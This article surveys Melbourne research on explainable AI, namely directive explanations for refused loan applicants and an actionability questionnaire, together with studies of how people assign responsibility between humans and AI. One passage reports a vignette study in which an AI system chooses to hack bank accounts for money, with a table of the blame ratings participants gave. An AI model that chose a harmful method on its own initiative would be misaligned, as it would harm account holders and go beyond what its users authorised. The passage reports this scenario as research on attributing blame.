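When Wouters and Vetere introduced Biometric Mirror in 2018, they proposed explainable AI as one remedy for decisions that nobody could question. A year later Vetere was working on what a good explanation would contain. The University of Melbourne lists a 2019 Australian Research Council grant among his projects, "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: A Human-Centred Approach". The main papers from it share a core team. Ronal Singh, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg, Eduardo Velloso and Vetere had already worked together on inferring intentions from gaze. Piers Howe, from Melbourne's school of psychology, and Paul Dourish, from the University of California, Irvine, joined them.

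Calling the work "human-centred" was partly a criticism of the field. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had warned in 2017 that AI researchers were relying on their own intuition to decide what counted as a good explanation, and the team wanted to ask other people.

### Advice for a refused applicant

Evan earns $30,000 a year and applies for a loan of $12,500. The lender's software rejects him because of his income. A counterfactual explanation is that he would have got the loan if he had earned more than $42,000. A directive explanation would also include something he could do, such as looking for a second job.

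*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) is about recourse, which means a person's chance of getting a different decision in future. The study includes an invented customer named Evan.

A program usually finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If x is the applicant's data, f is the lender's model and y′ is the decision the applicant wanted, the program looks for the altered data c that minimises:

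loss(f(c), y′) + distance(x, c)

The first term is large while the model still refuses the loan, and the second grows as c moves away from the applicant's real circumstances. The distance usually scales each change by how much that feature varies in the data, so that a $1,000 change in income doesn't count a thousand times as much as one extra credit card.

This calculation doesn't guarantee that the applicant can get from x to c. A program might report that someone with no defaults in the past five years would have got the loan, which is true but useless, since nobody can undo a default.

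Singh and colleagues treated the missing route as a planning problem. Their definition of a directive explanation adds a policy, π, that specifies what to do at each stage on the way from x to c. They modelled the route as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices with uncertain results. Each action can have a cost and some probability of failing. Evan, for example, might look for better-paid work and not find any. But the definition assumes that the lender's model stays the same. If the lender retrained the model while Evan was working two jobs, he could still be turned down.

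To find out whether people wanted this kind of advice, the team wrote 15 scenarios based on real loan records, covering nine refusals and six approvals. Each scenario came with three explanations of similar length. One gave only the counterfactual, one added a specific action such as paying off a car loan, and one added a general kind of action such as reducing total debt. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, drawing on financial advice websites and a simple prototype of their planner.

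Seventy workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played the role of a loan officer and ranked the explanations by how suitable each was for the customer. The team kept the responses of the 54 who gave meaningful reasons for their choices.

Specific advice came first in 49% of the 810 rankings, general advice in 26% and the bare counterfactual in 25%. The bare counterfactual came last in 52%. People wanted advice more when the customer was refused. The bare counterfactual came first in about 20% of rankings for refusals and 31% for approvals, where the explanation described what would have led to a refusal. One participant saw no need for any explanation after an approval, because "the customer doesn't care what might have happened".

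More people preferred to give no advice in Evan's case than in any other refusal. The suggestions were to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion, and many participants found them condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done", one wrote. Another thought the advice unreasonable during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants ranked one of the two directive explanations first for Evan.

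The researchers pointed out that financial websites routinely give the same advice. People may welcome it there but resent it from a lender that has just refused them. The team suggested that income might be a "semi-protected" feature, one that a person can sometimes change but that needs careful handling in an explanation, much as doctors are advised to take care when discussing weight.

The study's biggest weakness is that none of the participants was in Evan's position. A real applicant might find the advice more insulting than a loan officer expects, or need it more. The team also collected no information about the participants' backgrounds, and it measured which explanations they preferred rather than which ones helped.

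The journal version, by Singh, Miller and colleagues (2023), widened the research to two online studies, one quantitative and one qualitative, and added a second subject, employee satisfaction. People again preferred both kinds of directive explanation to the bare counterfactual, and their preferences again varied with the person and the social setting. The 2021 preprint had suggested that software could ask applicants which actions were realistic for them. This would probably produce better advice, but applicants would have to disclose more about their lives to a lender that already holds much of their data.

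### Measuring whether people can act on an explanation

In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) offered a questionnaire for assessing whether explanations are actionable. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify how to change the decision. Many researchers already called their explanations actionable, usually on their own judgement, which the questionnaire was meant to replace. A journal version followed in 2025.

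The team started from five existing instruments, from fields including patient education and computer security, and reduced 22 candidate questions to seven. The person rates whether the information:

- is clear and easy to understand
- helps them understand the reasons for the decision
- is relevant to their circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets them identify and correct misunderstandings about their situation
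- lets them identify at least one feasible action
- lets them break an action into explicit steps.

The item on social appropriateness reflects the earlier complaints about condescension. Only the item on misunderstandings directly addresses the possibility that the lender has its facts wrong. A lender could therefore score well on most of the questionnaire by giving good advice on how to meet a bad model's criteria.

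The researchers tested the questionnaire with 165 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. This time software generated the explanations, and the team used templates to put them into words. Besides counterfactual and directive explanations, the study included prototypical ones, which present a typical example from the data. Some participants imagined applying for a loan, and others imagined supervising an employee who, according to a model, was likely to resign.

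Half of the participants saw explanations in pairs and chose the more "actionable" one. The team didn't define the word for them, because its own definition had shaped the questionnaire. The other half rated explanations one at a time on the seven questions. If the questionnaire worked, the three types would rank in the same order under both methods.

The direct choices were clear. For both loans and resignations, people found directive explanations the most actionable, then counterfactual ones, then prototypical ones.

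The ratings only partly matched this order. Directive explanations differed significantly from prototypical ones on all seven questions for loans and on five for resignations. But directive and counterfactual explanations differed significantly on only two questions for loans (reasons and steps) and one for resignations (steps). Singh and colleagues regard the two sets of results as aligned, which is fair for the prototypical explanations but generous for the other two types. Those two did not differ significantly on the question about finding a feasible action, which is the closest to the team's own definition.

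One possible reason is that people work out the action for themselves. A participant remarked that the average person would know how to improve a credit score. If most applicants can do this, a directive explanation helps mainly by setting out the steps. The test may also have missed small differences, since only about 40 people rated the explanations for each subject, and a difference between two explanations is easier to notice side by side than to express in separate ratings.

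Singh and colleagues make clear that the questionnaire measures perceived actionability. None of the participants were applying for a real loan, so the results can't show whether a highly rated explanation would help anyone get one. The team left that question to future research.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI system

People may learn from an explanation why a decision went against them without learning who is responsible for it. Vetere and Velloso studied responsibility with Joe Brailsford, a Melbourne doctoral student who had been a designer and a commercial helicopter pilot. According to his profile at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, Brailsford studies what causes people to attribute responsibility in automated systems. He is interested in how this knowledge could shape guidelines for responsible products.

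The three researchers' 2024 conference paper, *Exploring the Association between Moral Foundations and Judgements of AI Behaviour*, deals with moral differences between the people judging AI. Moral foundations theory, which comes from social psychology, holds that moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority, and that people give these different weights. Two people might therefore agree about what an AI system did but disagree about whether it was wrong. If a monitoring system reported an employee for breaking a minor rule, someone who put authority first might approve, while someone who put care first might not. An association between moral foundations and judgements could help designers understand sharp disagreements that an average opinion can hide, but it would not show that people's moral outlook caused their judgements.

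Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) next studied how people divide responsibility for the outcomes of decisions shared between a person and an AI system. In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, they asked 321 participants about such outcomes, comparing the perspective of the person involved (the "actor") with that of an observer, and good outcomes with bad ones.

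Older research in psychology gave them reason to expect both to matter. People tend to attribute their own behaviour to circumstances and other people's to character. They also assign praise and blame unevenly, and bad events usually weigh more heavily than good ones.

Overall, participants were more likely to attribute greater responsibility to the AI system than to the person. The team reached this result using Bayesian modelling, which estimates how probable different effects are, and thematic analysis, which looks for patterns of meaning in qualitative data. The result combines successes and failures, so it doesn't mean that people simply blamed the AI. "Responsible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that someone caused an outcome, deserves blame or credit for it, or has a duty to put it right.

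Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, often found the opposite, with people holding the human more responsible. Their British and American participants read about a theft from bank accounts that involved a person and an AI system, and rated each separately from 0 to 100. The average ratings for blame depended heavily on who had decided to hack the accounts:

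| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

The different tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two papers' results. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the human when the AI chose the harmful method, which is consistent with the Melbourne result. They blamed the human more when the human ordered the crime or carried it out. In the Melbourne study, the person and the AI shared the decision, so the AI did more than follow orders. The Melbourne team also included good outcomes, while Carro and Lagnado studied only a crime.

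The tasks may not fully account for the difference. In the swapped stories, a person who followed an order to hack received a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that followed the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less autonomous, since a person can refuse an order. They also describe the wider evidence as mixed. In earlier studies, people blamed driverless cars more than the humans involved, judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a farm robot less than a human who made the same decision. The best way to test whether the tasks account for the difference would be to give both to the same participants, which neither team did.

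The choice of comparison matters too. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants imagined assessing loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI system, then used a slider to rate their own responsibility for a bad outcome. The researchers expected people to take more responsibility when their partner was an AI. This could be true without contradicting Brailsford and colleagues, because someone might accept 30% of the responsibility alongside a human colleague and 40% alongside an AI, and still assign the larger share to the AI.

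None of these experiments can establish who ought to bear responsibility. Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive rather than normative, and scholars generally hold that today's AI systems lack the kind of agency that moral or legal responsibility requires. An AI system also has no money to compensate a victim. If people blame only the system, the company that built it may benefit.

People do blame companies when they have a reason to think about them. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story included a developer that had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the theft. Their ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed. The Melbourne participants might also have divided responsibility differently if they had considered the manufacturer's part.

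Popular beliefs still have practical consequences, because courts often rely on common sense about what caused a harm. Research on those beliefs could help designers show who is accountable for a product. A company could also use it to design products that deflect blame from itself, so guidelines based on this research would need a separate argument about who should pay when something goes wrong.

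### Vetere's own statements on AI

These findings and arguments are the teams' collective work, and Vetere seems to have said little about AI on his own since 2018. His Building 4.0 CRC profile lists human-centred approaches to AI as a research interest but doesn't explain his views.

His recent projects show an interest in how technology changes work. The University of Melbourne lists a 2024 research contract on what "Industry 4.0" technologies, such as connected machines and automated production, mean for working practices. Its list of his scholarly works includes a 2025 article on the quality of future work and a 2025 workshop on relations between workers and robots. There appears to be no public talk, interview or article in which Vetere speaks for himself about AI regulation or the risks of advanced AI.
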